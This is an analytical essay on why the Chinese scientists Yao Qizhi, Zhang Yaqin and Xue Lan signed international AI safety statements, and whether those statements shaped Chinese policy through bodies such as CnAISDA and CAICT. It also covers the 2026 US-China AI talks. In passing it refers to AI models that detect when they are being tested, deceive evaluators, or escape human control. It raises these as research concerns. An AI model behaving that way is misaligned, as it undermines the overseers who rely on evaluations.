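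Agile governance is somewhat hard to reconcile with the IDAIS statements. An agile regulator lets companies proceed and corrects mistakes later, whereas the Venice signatories wanted developers of the most capable models to present a safety case first. Shutting a country out of world markets would also be a very heavy punishment. Xue could reply that he makes an exception for clear dangers, and that a catastrophe is one because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. He has not specified where the exception begins.

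He relies on gentler pressure when he discusses international bodies in China. He told *People's Daily* that the UN's 193 members give it legitimacy, so a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure faces moral condemnation. He presented WAICO as a way to turn UN ideas into action. He didn't mention the auditors or market penalties he had endorsed in Beijing. He may have left them out because of the audience, or because the interviewer didn't ask.

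### What else they signed

Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The paper warns of an irreversible loss of human control and sets out a detailed programme for preventing it. It calls for governments to be ready to license the most powerful systems and to halt their development if worrying capabilities appear. It also calls for national institutions and international governance to enforce safety standards, and for developers to make safety cases. Co-writing the paper is probably better evidence of conviction than signing a short letter, because co-authors share responsibility for a scientific paper's argument.

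In September 2025 Yao, Zhang and Xue also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised to coincide with the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They did not specify the red lines or ask for a new organisation. In their explanatory notes, the organisers suggest a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but warn that the notes may not reflect every signatory's views. The three therefore appear to want an enforceable agreement, but their signatures do not show that they support creating an AI inspectorate.

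A much more radical statement followed a month later. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Governments would lift the ban only once there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Yao as a signatory, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* lists both Yao and Zhang. The evidence that Xue signed is weaker. Zeng Yi, who spoke alongside Xue in Washington, described him as having joined the statement, and Xue did not correct him.

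This statement goes furthest beyond Chinese policy. Official texts urge vigilance about self-improving AI, but none forbids companies to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had publicly presented superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal only a month before. The condition about public support is also unusual for China. The signatories did not explain how anyone would measure such support, particularly in a country without competitive elections. They also named no institution to enforce the ban or decide when to end it.

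The Singapore Consensus is at the other extreme. Yao, Zhang and Xue sat on the steering committee for the 2026 edition, and Zhang and Xue helped plan the first in 2025. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call it a scientific consensus on research and "not a policy document". The contributors want researchers to develop, for example, evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, which is directly relevant to Yao's worry about deception. They also want methods to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so thoroughly that nobody can easily train it back in.

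They do acknowledge that research alone is not enough and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt safe practices, but they leave the choice of incentives to governments. They also argue that countries can agree on research priorities at "little to no competitive cost". That may be why people from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group contributed, in a personal capacity, whereas very few employees of large Chinese companies have signed the IDAIS statements.

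| Text | Yao | Zhang | Xue | Main demand | Relation to Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on AI Risk*, 2023 | Not listed | Signed | Not listed | Make extinction risk a global priority; no measures | Stronger language, but nothing to implement |
| *Science* paper, 2024 | Co-author | Co-author | Co-author | Licensing, safety cases and institutions to enforce standards | Exceeds |
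| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Enforceable international agreement | Exceeds |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Probably signed | Ban with conditions for lifting it; no institution | Exceeds, and diverges from company practice |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Steering committee | Steering committee | Steering committee | Research agenda | Largely tracks |

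These texts are not independent evidence, because Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who convened the first dialogue with Yao and Zhang, endorsed all of them. Someone who trusts these colleagues may sign the next letter partly because they ask. The range of the texts matters more than their number. Yao and Zhang joined both the research agenda and the call for a ban, though a cautious scholar could have joined only the first.

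### Belief in the danger

The simplest explanation is that the three men think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If so, one would expect them to give Chinese and foreign audiences the same warnings, to have begun warning people before it was politically convenient, and to accept measures that require sacrifices.

Much of the evidence fits the view that they signed out of sincere concern about AI risk. Xue ranked loss of control as the most worrying risk in the Party's own newspaper, where he had no need to impress Western scientists. Zhang signed the extinction statement in May 2023, before Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The Politburo had told officials that April to promote artificial general intelligence while guarding against its risks, so Zhang was not alone in his concern, but "extinction" was a far stronger word than officials used. The Carnegie Endowment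 traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, well before these statements.

The Chinese text of the Ditchley statement is also slightly more alarming than the English one. In English, the signatories believe AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while in Chinese they believe it "will" (将). This may not mean that Yao and Zhang were willing to go further in their own language, since such details can be accidents of translation. The English London declaration has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. That mismatch is no reason to think the Chinese signatories expected different losses.

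Yao heads a college that trains AI researchers, and Zhang founded an institute that develops AI for industry, so one might doubt that they fear AI could end humanity. The same doubt applies to the American executives who signed the 2023 statement and then built much more powerful models. The signatories may not believe what they signed, or they may think the benefits are worth having and the danger can be avoided if governments act. Yao's remark about better lives under good governance supports the second explanation, as does the superintelligence statement, which would leave most AI research untouched.

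The best explanation for the content of what they signed is therefore that they believed it, though probably not equally strongly. Yao has warned of existential risks in his own words. Zhang has signed such warnings several times, but his own comments at the dialogues are more restrained. Xue clearly takes loss of control seriously, but the scenario he called "frightening" in Washington was a few countries and companies owning the most powerful tools while everyone else has nothing.

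### Influence at home

A scholar might also sign because international recognition makes officials more likely to listen. If so, the signatories would publicise the statements in China, emphasise their effect on policy and choose demands that officials could accept.

Zhang's and Yao's institutes both publicised the London declaration. Tsinghua University reports that Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum led a delegation to Yao's college in March 2026 for a joint seminar on AI safety. Zhang's remark after Venice shows that he cares about reaching governments. Carnegie counts Yao and Xue among China's "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials adopt it.

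But an academic who mainly wanted influence would choose safer texts, such as the Singapore Consensus, which offers famous colleagues, international attention and almost no political risk. Yao and Zhang risked looking unrealistic to officials who want China to lead in AI when they joined a call to ban superintelligence. The red lines call could also have embarrassed them, because its signatories include Audrey Tang, listed as Taiwan's cyber ambassador, a post that Beijing does not recognise. They may not have known that Tang would sign, but someone carefully managing a reputation with Beijing would have had a reason to ask.

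A desire for influence is also largely compatible with sincere belief, because a person who fears a catastrophe will want to persuade the officials who could prevent it. The two motives would lead to different behavior only if the signatories dropped a demand whenever it became unwelcome at home. Xue didn't mention penalties in an interview with *People's Daily*, which could be a small example of this, but the evidence is weak because it is a single interview and the newspaper chose the questions.

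### A seat at the table and a share of the benefits

The Chinese signatories may also have signed because they did not want Western scientists and governments to write the rules alone. A scholar with this motive would emphasise equal participation, common standards, help for poorer countries and a prominent role for China.

In Washington, Xue proposed that China and the United States work together to spread AI skills to countries that lack them. In the *People's Daily* interview, he argued that China has the companies and talent to lead, and saw little reason at present to expect more from the United States. He also said that Chinese companies gain customers when they help other countries install AI, and may learn of new applications they can bring home.

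Yao has a similar ambition for Shanghai, where he was born. He told Yicai that the city could attract overseas experts and become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety. He said this at the World AI Conference, where praise for the host city was to be expected, but holding a meeting of the dialogues in Shanghai helps his case.

Other Tsinghua scholars openly discuss the contest over rules. In a 2025 China Daily commentary, one described the competition to define AI risk as a necessary stage of global governance, in which countries try different models and learn from one another. Some American officials also see a contest, but a less friendly one. After the Washington panel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. A Chinese scholar who read this would have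 good reason to want to help draft the rules.

This motive explains the red lines call and the Singapore Consensus reasonably well, since both let Chinese experts help decide what counts as dangerous. It explains the superintelligence statement poorly, because a ban offers China no training places, exports or special role.

There is no direct evidence that Yao or Zhang supported a ban to help China catch up with the United States. A sceptic would point out that American companies have the strongest models, so a halt would set them back more and give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. This argument has some force, but it requires the signatories to have expected American companies to stop, which nobody could count on in 2025. A ban that both countries observed would also prevent Chinese companies from taking the lead, and a nationalist would surely want them to take it. Xue clearly considers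 a Chinese role and a fair share of the benefits important in their own right, but Zhang's comments on the dialogues barely mention either.

### What the state tolerates or welcomes

Western critics often suspect that prominent Chinese academics sign only what the Party wants them to sign. Officials may have asked the scientists to raise certain ideas abroad, or may merely have let them speak. If officials asked, the demands should resemble official policy and the government should later take them up. If officials merely allowed it, the scientists should receive little more than friendly press coverage and go unpunished.

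The press coverage has been friendly. In February 2026 the state-run China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview, headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which a *People's Daily* commentator questioned Zeng Yi about the call for a ban. Zeng warned against an AI arms race and said the world needed an effective international institution to coordinate governance and ensure safety. The editors added that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's own and described the proposed prohibition as "temporary". Still, they would hardly have printed the interview if the authorities had considered the topic forbidden.

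Senior officials had also made it easier for the scientists to speak out. MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang as telling the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. By the time Yao and Zhang signed the superintelligence statement that October, they could argue that they were taking his warning seriously, though the statement's wording was far stronger than his.

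Nothing in the public record shows that officials asked any of the three to sign. The content of the statements makes such a request unlikely, at least for the boldest demands. A government testing foreign reactions to international audits would presumably show some interest in audits itself, but official descriptions of WAICO do not mention them. If officials wanted to use the scientists to appear cooperative, without intending to follow their advice, a moderate text such as the Singapore Consensus would have worked just as well, and it does not endorse a ban that Chinese companies would have to obey.

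It is much more plausible that the authorities tolerated the signing. Professors at Tsinghua could not easily have kept signing such statements, and publicising them on university websites, if the authorities had objected. But toleration explains only why the three were able to sign. Many other eminent Chinese researchers were equally free to sign and did not. Zhou Bowen, for example, sat on the 2026 Singapore steering committee with all three, but his name is missing from the Shanghai statement.

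This is all inference, because the government has never publicly opposed one of these statements. If it did, a signatory who cared mainly about official approval would stop speaking out, while one who was convinced of the danger would look for a permitted way to continue, perhaps by researching how to test models instead of calling for a ban. On the present evidence, Yao and Zhang seem more likely to be the second kind. Xue is harder to place because he believes the danger is real but also believes in the official programme for spreading AI, and he has not yet had to choose between them.

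## How the statements reach Chinese policymakers

Yao, Zhang and Xue cannot make rules themselves, so their views affect Chinese policy only if officials act on them. They and their co-signatories can reach officials in several ways. They have presented statements at meetings, some advise the government, and others work for state institutes that prepare technical policy. Since 2025 several have also represented China abroad through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). There is good evidence that officials have heard the scientists' demands, but much less evidence that they changed policy because of them.

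### Meetings with officials and executives

The scientists presented their red lines to officials and company heads in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, names only one of those officials and company heads, Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. Lee did not sign the statement. Almost a year later his company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by developers to set risk thresholds, which governments had launched at a summit in Seoul. The meeting may have helped to persuade him, but the governments collecting signatures may have done so too.

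Shortly before the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, according to Concordia AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, joined them. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The organisers say the scientists presented the Shanghai statement at meetings, but it is unclear whether these were the meetings they meant.

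Chen spoke of steering AI towards a "beneficial, safe, and fair future". The foreign ministry used almost the same words a year later to describe the aims of WAICO, so the phrase was probably official wording rather than a response to Hinton. Few scientists get to speak to a Politburo member about AI, but the official summaries of both meetings leave out the risks discussed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Chen heard about deceptive models or only about the general need for safety.

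### Advisory posts

Advisers can raise a subject many times, including while officials are still drafting a text. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that scholars tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them on policy, while company executives have less influence on public debate than in the United States.

Xue has the most useful position of the three. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Yao's influence depends more on prestige. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work, which makes officials more likely to listen to him but gives him no formal role in policy. Zeng Yi sits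 on the national AI governance committee, and Fu Ying has worked in the foreign ministry.

Advice of this kind is confidential, and no public record shows Xue giving an IDAIS statement to the State Council or any official asking him about one.

The Politburo has also heard about AI from scientists outside the dialogues, at its two collective study sessions on the subject. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, briefed the first in 2018, and Zheng Nanning briefed the second in April 2025. Neither man signed at any of the first four IDAIS meetings, but both have warned about AI that improves itself. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. China's leaders could therefore have learned about loss of control without the cross-border statements.

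### Signatories from state institutes

Wei Kai and Hu Naying, the two Shanghai signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), are closer to the daily work of regulation. Wei directs CAICT's AI institute. Both also hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, and Hu chairs an alliance group on AI safety governance.

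In December 2024 the alliance persuaded 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, to endorse commitments to fund safety teams, test their models and allow some outside oversight. CAICT then asked the companies to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out these commitments, citing the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. By July CAICT had collected 43 common practices, though Concordia AI found the published summaries too generic to show what any one company did.

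This could be an effective route for the scientists' ideas. Wei and Hu could, for example, ask every company how it tests whether a model deceives its evaluators, which would give companies a reason to start testing even if no law required it. But the commitments came seven months before Wei and Hu signed the Shanghai statement, and the commitments resemble those made in Seoul more than any IDAIS text. CAICT was already working on the subject when its staff joined the dialogue, so their signatures are better evidence of CAICT's existing interest than of the dialogue's influence.

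### CnAISDA

CnAISDA is the closest thing the signatories have to their own institution. The idea for it came from abroad. In November 2023 Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. At a conference in Beijing the following June, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a Chinese equivalent after Max Tegmark, an American physicist and IDAIS signatory, raised the subject.

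Several groups then competed for the role. Organisations with similar names appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and in September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations mentioning a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Two months later the existing institutes held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco, without China as a member. Fu's centre at Tsinghua published a briefing on the meeting in advance. Singer and colleagues think the government chose a network so that it could include the rival institutions without choosing between them.

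CnAISDA dates from February 2025, although some sources give June. DigiChina described CnAISDA's website on 6 February. CnAISDA's members launched it on 11 February at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, as Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reported the next day. Tsinghua's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) also gives February 2025 as the official launch date. The June date probably comes from the study by Singer and colleagues, which appeared on 16 June 2025 and brought CnAISDA to wider attention.

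It has eight founding members:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **Laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Institutes under the industry ministry:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

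No director has been announced. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 AI Frontiers article with the same authors as the Carnegie study, names seven leading figures: Fu, Yao, Xue, Zeng, Wei Kai, Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All except Zhou have signed at least one IDAIS statement.

CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, organises events and can advise the government. It has no known power to inspect a company, demand access to a model or delay a release. In October 2025 it had no staff of its own and no budget, and its website was only in English. Some of its members test models for dangerous capabilities, but they were already doing so before CnAISDA existed.

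CnAISDA's relationship with the state is close but vague. Fu said that it had government support, and Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, confirmed this publicly in July 2025. At the 2026 World AI Conference, CnAISDA held a closed meeting for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and named misuse, long-term loss of control and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. The scientists got a Chinese safety institute, but it talks to foreigners and does not supervise companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) lists CnAISDA as one of many bodies with a stake in AI safety and finds that Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks.

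### Statements and official texts in order

An official text can only have been influenced by a statement that came before it, so dates rule out some claims of influence.

| Date | Statements and foreign policy | Chinese texts and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | | Ethical norms require human control of AI |
| October 2023 | Ditchley statement | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeats the demand for human control |
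| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce safety institutes | China signs the Bletchley Declaration |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement on red lines | |
| July 2024 | | Expert report on AI safety as a global public good; Party decision on AI safety oversight |
| September 2024 | Venice statement | First version of TC260's framework |
| February 2025 | | CnAISDA launched; revised National Emergency Response Plan includes AI |
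| April 2025 | | Politburo study session on AI |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement | Global AI Governance Action Plan |
| April 2026 | London declaration | |
| July 2026 | | Xi calls for early warning and measures against loss of control |

The Party's decision of July 2024 looks most like a case of influence. It came four months after the scientists presented their red lines to officials in Beijing, and it put the Central Committee's authority behind AI safety oversight. Sheehan translates the clause more literally as a call to "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Party placed it in a passage on public safety, alongside food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity, which suggests that the leadership was thinking of large-scale dangers and not only of what chatbots may say about politics.

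The clause is one line long and names none of the five red lines. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. In a later *People's Daily* article, a senior official in Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Party decisions also take months to draft, so a meeting in March left little time to add a new subject. The scientists may have strengthened support for the clause, but its content can be explained without their influence.

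It is harder to judge whether the scientists' statements influenced the April 2025 study session. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Seven months earlier in Venice, the scientists had asked states to prepare for AI emergencies, so the timing is consistent with influence.

The vocabulary, however, was already familiar in Chinese disaster planning. The July 2024 decision had called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention" in biosecurity, two months before the Venice statement. In February 2025 the government added AI to the risks to be monitored under its emergency plan, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later Xi led another Politburo session, on public safety, which grouped AI with natural disasters and unsafe food. By April officials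 only had to apply an existing method to AI in more detail. This is a simpler explanation than that they borrowed from the Venice statement, although the statement may have made the choice seem more reasonable.

### Where the ideas came from

Human control of AI was Chinese policy before the dialogues began, so they cannot have been its source. Party leaders had long wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan thinks they mainly meant that the state should control the technology. The 2021 norms applied the idea to AI systems themselves, two years before Ditchley. Xue, who chaired the committee behind the norms, may well have been a source of the policy.

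The phrase "global public good" also appeared in a Chinese document first. In July 2024, two months before the Venice signatories made it the centre of their statement, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, with Xue as lead drafter. They argued that governments should pay for tools such as risk tests and share them widely. Xue and two researchers from the laboratory then signed in Venice. A Chinese idea probably entered the international statement and returned to China with the backing of better-known signatories. Premier Li Qiang made a different claim when he called AI an international public good in July 2025. He was arguing for wider access to the technology, whereas the scientists wanted everyone to pay for making it safe.

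By contrast, the history of CnAISDA shows that the safety institute came from British and American policy. The dialogues helped only indirectly, by keeping the institute's future founders in touch with foreign colleagues.

The clearest textual link runs from the Venice statement to CnAISDA's founding document. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reproduces the Venice statement in Chinese. In that version, the signatories say that the international community's positive first steps show that countries can cooperate on AI safety and governance despite geopolitical tensions. The opening paragraph of CnAISDA's document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, has a sentence with the same structure and much of the same wording. The document also calls for scientific consensus on red lines, and for the means to stop people distributing and operating dangerous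 models. The Beijing signatories had given the second of these as a reason for registration.

The drafters had almost certainly read the IDAIS texts or helped to write them. Yao's and Xue's institutes organised the launch. The link therefore shows that the signatories brought their wording into a government-backed body, but not that they convinced anyone new.

CnAISDA's Chinese text borrows from the Venice text but changes cooperation on "safety and governance" to cooperation on "development and safety governance". Its English version leaves out "development" in that sentence. The English version also calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning about such systems. The Chinese wording is weaker because a warning alone does not oblige a developer to act.

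After TC260 published its framework in September 2024, researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, wrote a commentary on it for a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity agency. They described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and cited warnings from Hinton and the Venice meeting. Concordia AI takes this as evidence that the dialogues inform Chinese experts who do not attend them. The commentary is good evidence of that, and better than any report of an official's enthusiasm. But the researchers were interpreting a framework that already existed, so their commentary cannot show that the Venice meeting shaped it.

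### Claims of influence and the Carnegie analyses

The claims of influence are modest and hard to check. They include the officials' reported enthusiasm in Beijing and Zhang's description of the statements as a reference for governments. Organisers have an interest in showing funders and future participants that the meetings matter, and officials may express enthusiasm out of politeness without acting on it.

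Singer and colleagues at Carnegie are more cautious. They think the April 2025 session suggests that the group around CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership, but they also describe the group as a minority in a policy community that cares mostly about development. In their view, the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and whether the group could change domestic policy was still an open question. Official backing therefore doesn't show that the government follows the scientists' advice at home.

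Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement, so Carnegie is not a wholly independent judge either. This does not discredit its researchers, who point out many of CnAISDA's weaknesses.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), also from Carnegie, offers a rival explanation, arguing that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles depending on how strong China believes its technology and economy to be. For example, officials softened the final 2023 rules for generative AI while they were trying to revive growth after the pandemic, just as prominent scientists were beginning to issue public warnings. The firmer safety language of 2025 came after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, when officials had less reason to fear that China was far behind. If this is right, scientists can supply ideas when leaders want them but have little influence over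 when that happens.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) similarly expects each government to make its most important safety decisions at home and out of self-interest. He still thinks unofficial dialogues are useful because they can spread better ways to test for dangerous capabilities. A Chinese laboratory might adopt a foreign test for deception because it wants safer models, even if its government rejects every proposal for international audits. A search for matching words in Party documents could easily miss this kind of influence.

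### How official priorities shape the message

The state also influences the scientists. University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues note that universities keep their research priorities in line with national goals. Scholars who want policymakers to listen therefore have good reason to present a new concern as part of an existing policy.

Xue introduced CnAISDA at its launch as a way to implement Xi's Initiative. Its founding document puts the United Nations at the centre of global governance, as Beijing prefers, and repeats the official slogan of "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". The word order of its name also depends on the audience, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese. CAICT opens its January 2026 report on AI safety governance with the State Council's plan to spread AI through the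 economy, and describes safety as a core that must be built into the "flywheel" of development.

Fu's position on open models shows more clearly how a signatory can support the dialogues in general while defending her government on a disputed point. In a newspaper article about CnAISDA's launch, she challenged Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing and Venice statements with her, over his warnings about releasing powerful models openly. She accepted that people may misuse open models more easily but argued that openness helps others find problems. Her position is close to Chinese policy and may also be her sincere view.

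The pressure has limits. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, an event with strong official backing, Yao said of powerful AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Nobody seems to have punished him, and seven months later he was a main speaker at CnAISDA's launch, where he spoke mostly about cooperation and AI's benefits. The state apparently lets an eminent scientist describe the danger in such strong terms, but his message becomes milder when he speaks for China.

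*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports official pushback against calls to slow AI development, and scepticism rather than outright rejection among Chinese technology and policy experts. If signatories now stop mentioning a pause, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the signatories have changed their minds or are avoiding an argument they would lose.

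### Evidence that would settle the question

The best evidence of influence would be successive drafts of an official text. The case would be strong if a clause on deceptive models appeared only after officials had met the Shanghai signatories, and a drafter confirmed where it came from. This evidence may be available for some texts because China publishes some drafts for comment, especially draft standards, but drafts of Party decisions stay secret.

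When drafts are unavailable, an unusual demand that appears in both a statement and an official text is better evidence of influence than a common one. Almost any government worried about AI would ask for human control and emergency plans. Far fewer would independently decide that leading developers should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as the Ditchley signatories proposed, or that a developer must present a safety case before further training. None of the official texts in the table contains either demand.

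Action that requires sacrifice would also be stronger evidence of the scientists' influence than speeches. One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert responses to Xi's speech of July 2026, suggests watching whether the speech leads to faster technical safety research or only to tighter control of the industry. Possible restrictions on Chinese open models are a good test, because officials might impose them out of fear of dangerous capabilities, which the London signatories share, or to keep valuable technology in China. The scientists' argument would be the more likely source if the rules exempted models that passed tests for cyberattack and biological capabilities, but not if they covered commercially valuable models regardless of test results.

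## What the signatures show about what Beijing would accept

Official texts show few clear signs of the scientists' influence, but their signatures may still indicate what the Chinese government would accept. On one reading, Beijing is open to binding limits on AI and lets its scientists say so before its diplomats can. On another, the signers are a small group with good foreign connections who gave up nothing by signing and committed no one in power. Official conduct in 2026 is a reasonable test of both readings, because Chinese officials had to respond that year to American offers of talks, a proposal to slow AI development and a series of accidents with AI systems.

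### Signs that Beijing is open to limits

The authorities have tolerated the signatures since 2023, although professors at Tsinghua depend on the state for their posts and much of their funding. If the government considered binding limits unthinkable, it could easily have had the universities stop the signing.

Beijing has also accepted one firm limit, human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, after unofficial talks on AI. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue on AI and international security between Tsinghua's security studies centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which began in October 2019 and has held 14 rounds. Xi and Biden agreed to this limit five years after the first round. If this sequence is a guide, we could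 expect some of the IDAIS proposals to become official policy after a similar delay.

State-backed researchers are also acquiring the skills that enforcement would require. Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, found the results of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks similar to his company's. A government that only wanted to look concerned would have little need for such tests.

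Each piece of this evidence also has a less hopeful explanation. Officials may let scholars float ideas because they can disown them later. The experts may have had little influence on the nuclear agreement, since both governments had obvious reasons of their own to keep software from launching missiles. Tests at a Chinese laboratory are useful to China even if no foreigner sees the results.

### Signs that the signatures are cheap

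An IDAIS signature creates no duties. Yao can endorse international audits without opening his institute to an auditor, because no such auditor exists. Meanwhile, Beijing gains a reputation for responsibility. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who wrote about the talks for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, points out that either government may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as wanting to look like a responsible power or to delay binding rules.

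The group is also small. Four of the six most frequent Chinese signatories (Yao, Zhang, Xue and Fu Ying) work at Tsinghua or have a centre there, and these frequent signatories know their Western colleagues best. Tsinghua is less dominant in the wider group. Only five of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai, or six counting Fu, had connections to the university.

The absences are more serious. The first four lists of signatories include no serving minister and nobody from the Ministry of State Security, the police, the armed forces or the internet regulator. Most of the leading Chinese AI developers are also missing, including Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

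These absences differ in significance. A signature from a minister or a security agency would turn an unofficial text into something close to government policy, so both would have good reason not to sign in any country. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for a system to control AI risks, so his ministry does take an interest in the subject, although he was talking about control by the Chinese state.

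The companies' absence is better evidence of reluctance. Staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and 17 companies endorsed domestic safety commitments. The companies are evidently willing to support a research agenda, or promises whose meaning they can largely decide themselves. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has recently spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation. But nobody from DeepSeek has signed a statement that would let outside experts halt its training runs.

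Some of the signatories advise officials or work on the technical side of policy, so dismissing the whole group as outsiders would go too far. Signatories in these roles can put ideas in front of officials, but they can't make commitments on their behalf.

If Beijing is open to binding limits, its officials would probably propose some when they get the chance, or at least ask for ways to check compliance. If the sceptics are right, officials would probably warn of danger and agree to further meetings, but avoid anything a foreign government could hold them to.

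### Geneva and the May agreement

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that a second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025.

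Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start a new AI dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* points out. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking for the American side, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", which could mean almost any safety measure.

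Outsiders therefore have to infer what China wanted. One aim was recognition as an equal. The foreign ministry described the two countries as major AI powers that should work together on development and governance. Xiao wrote in September that Beijing had called for technical discussions free of politics but had not yet published a clear agenda, so the United States was shaping many of the proposed items.

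Another likely aim was better access to chips, which the Fudan analysts call the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. By the time of the visit, Washington had reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies. But under American rules from January 2026, the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the American government would take a share of the revenue. Chinese officials and companies worried that someone might tamper with the chips or install a back door on the way. The analysts concluded that China wanted to talk about AI safety and supply chains but was unlikely to accept case-by-case approval in place of fair market access.

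This dispute is a bad sign for the Venice signatories' idea of verifying claims about training runs with mechanisms built into AI chips. If Beijing suspects a back door whenever Americans test a chip, it is unlikely to welcome an American-designed mechanism inside one. Chinese engineers would at least have to be able to inspect the mechanism, and probably to help design it.

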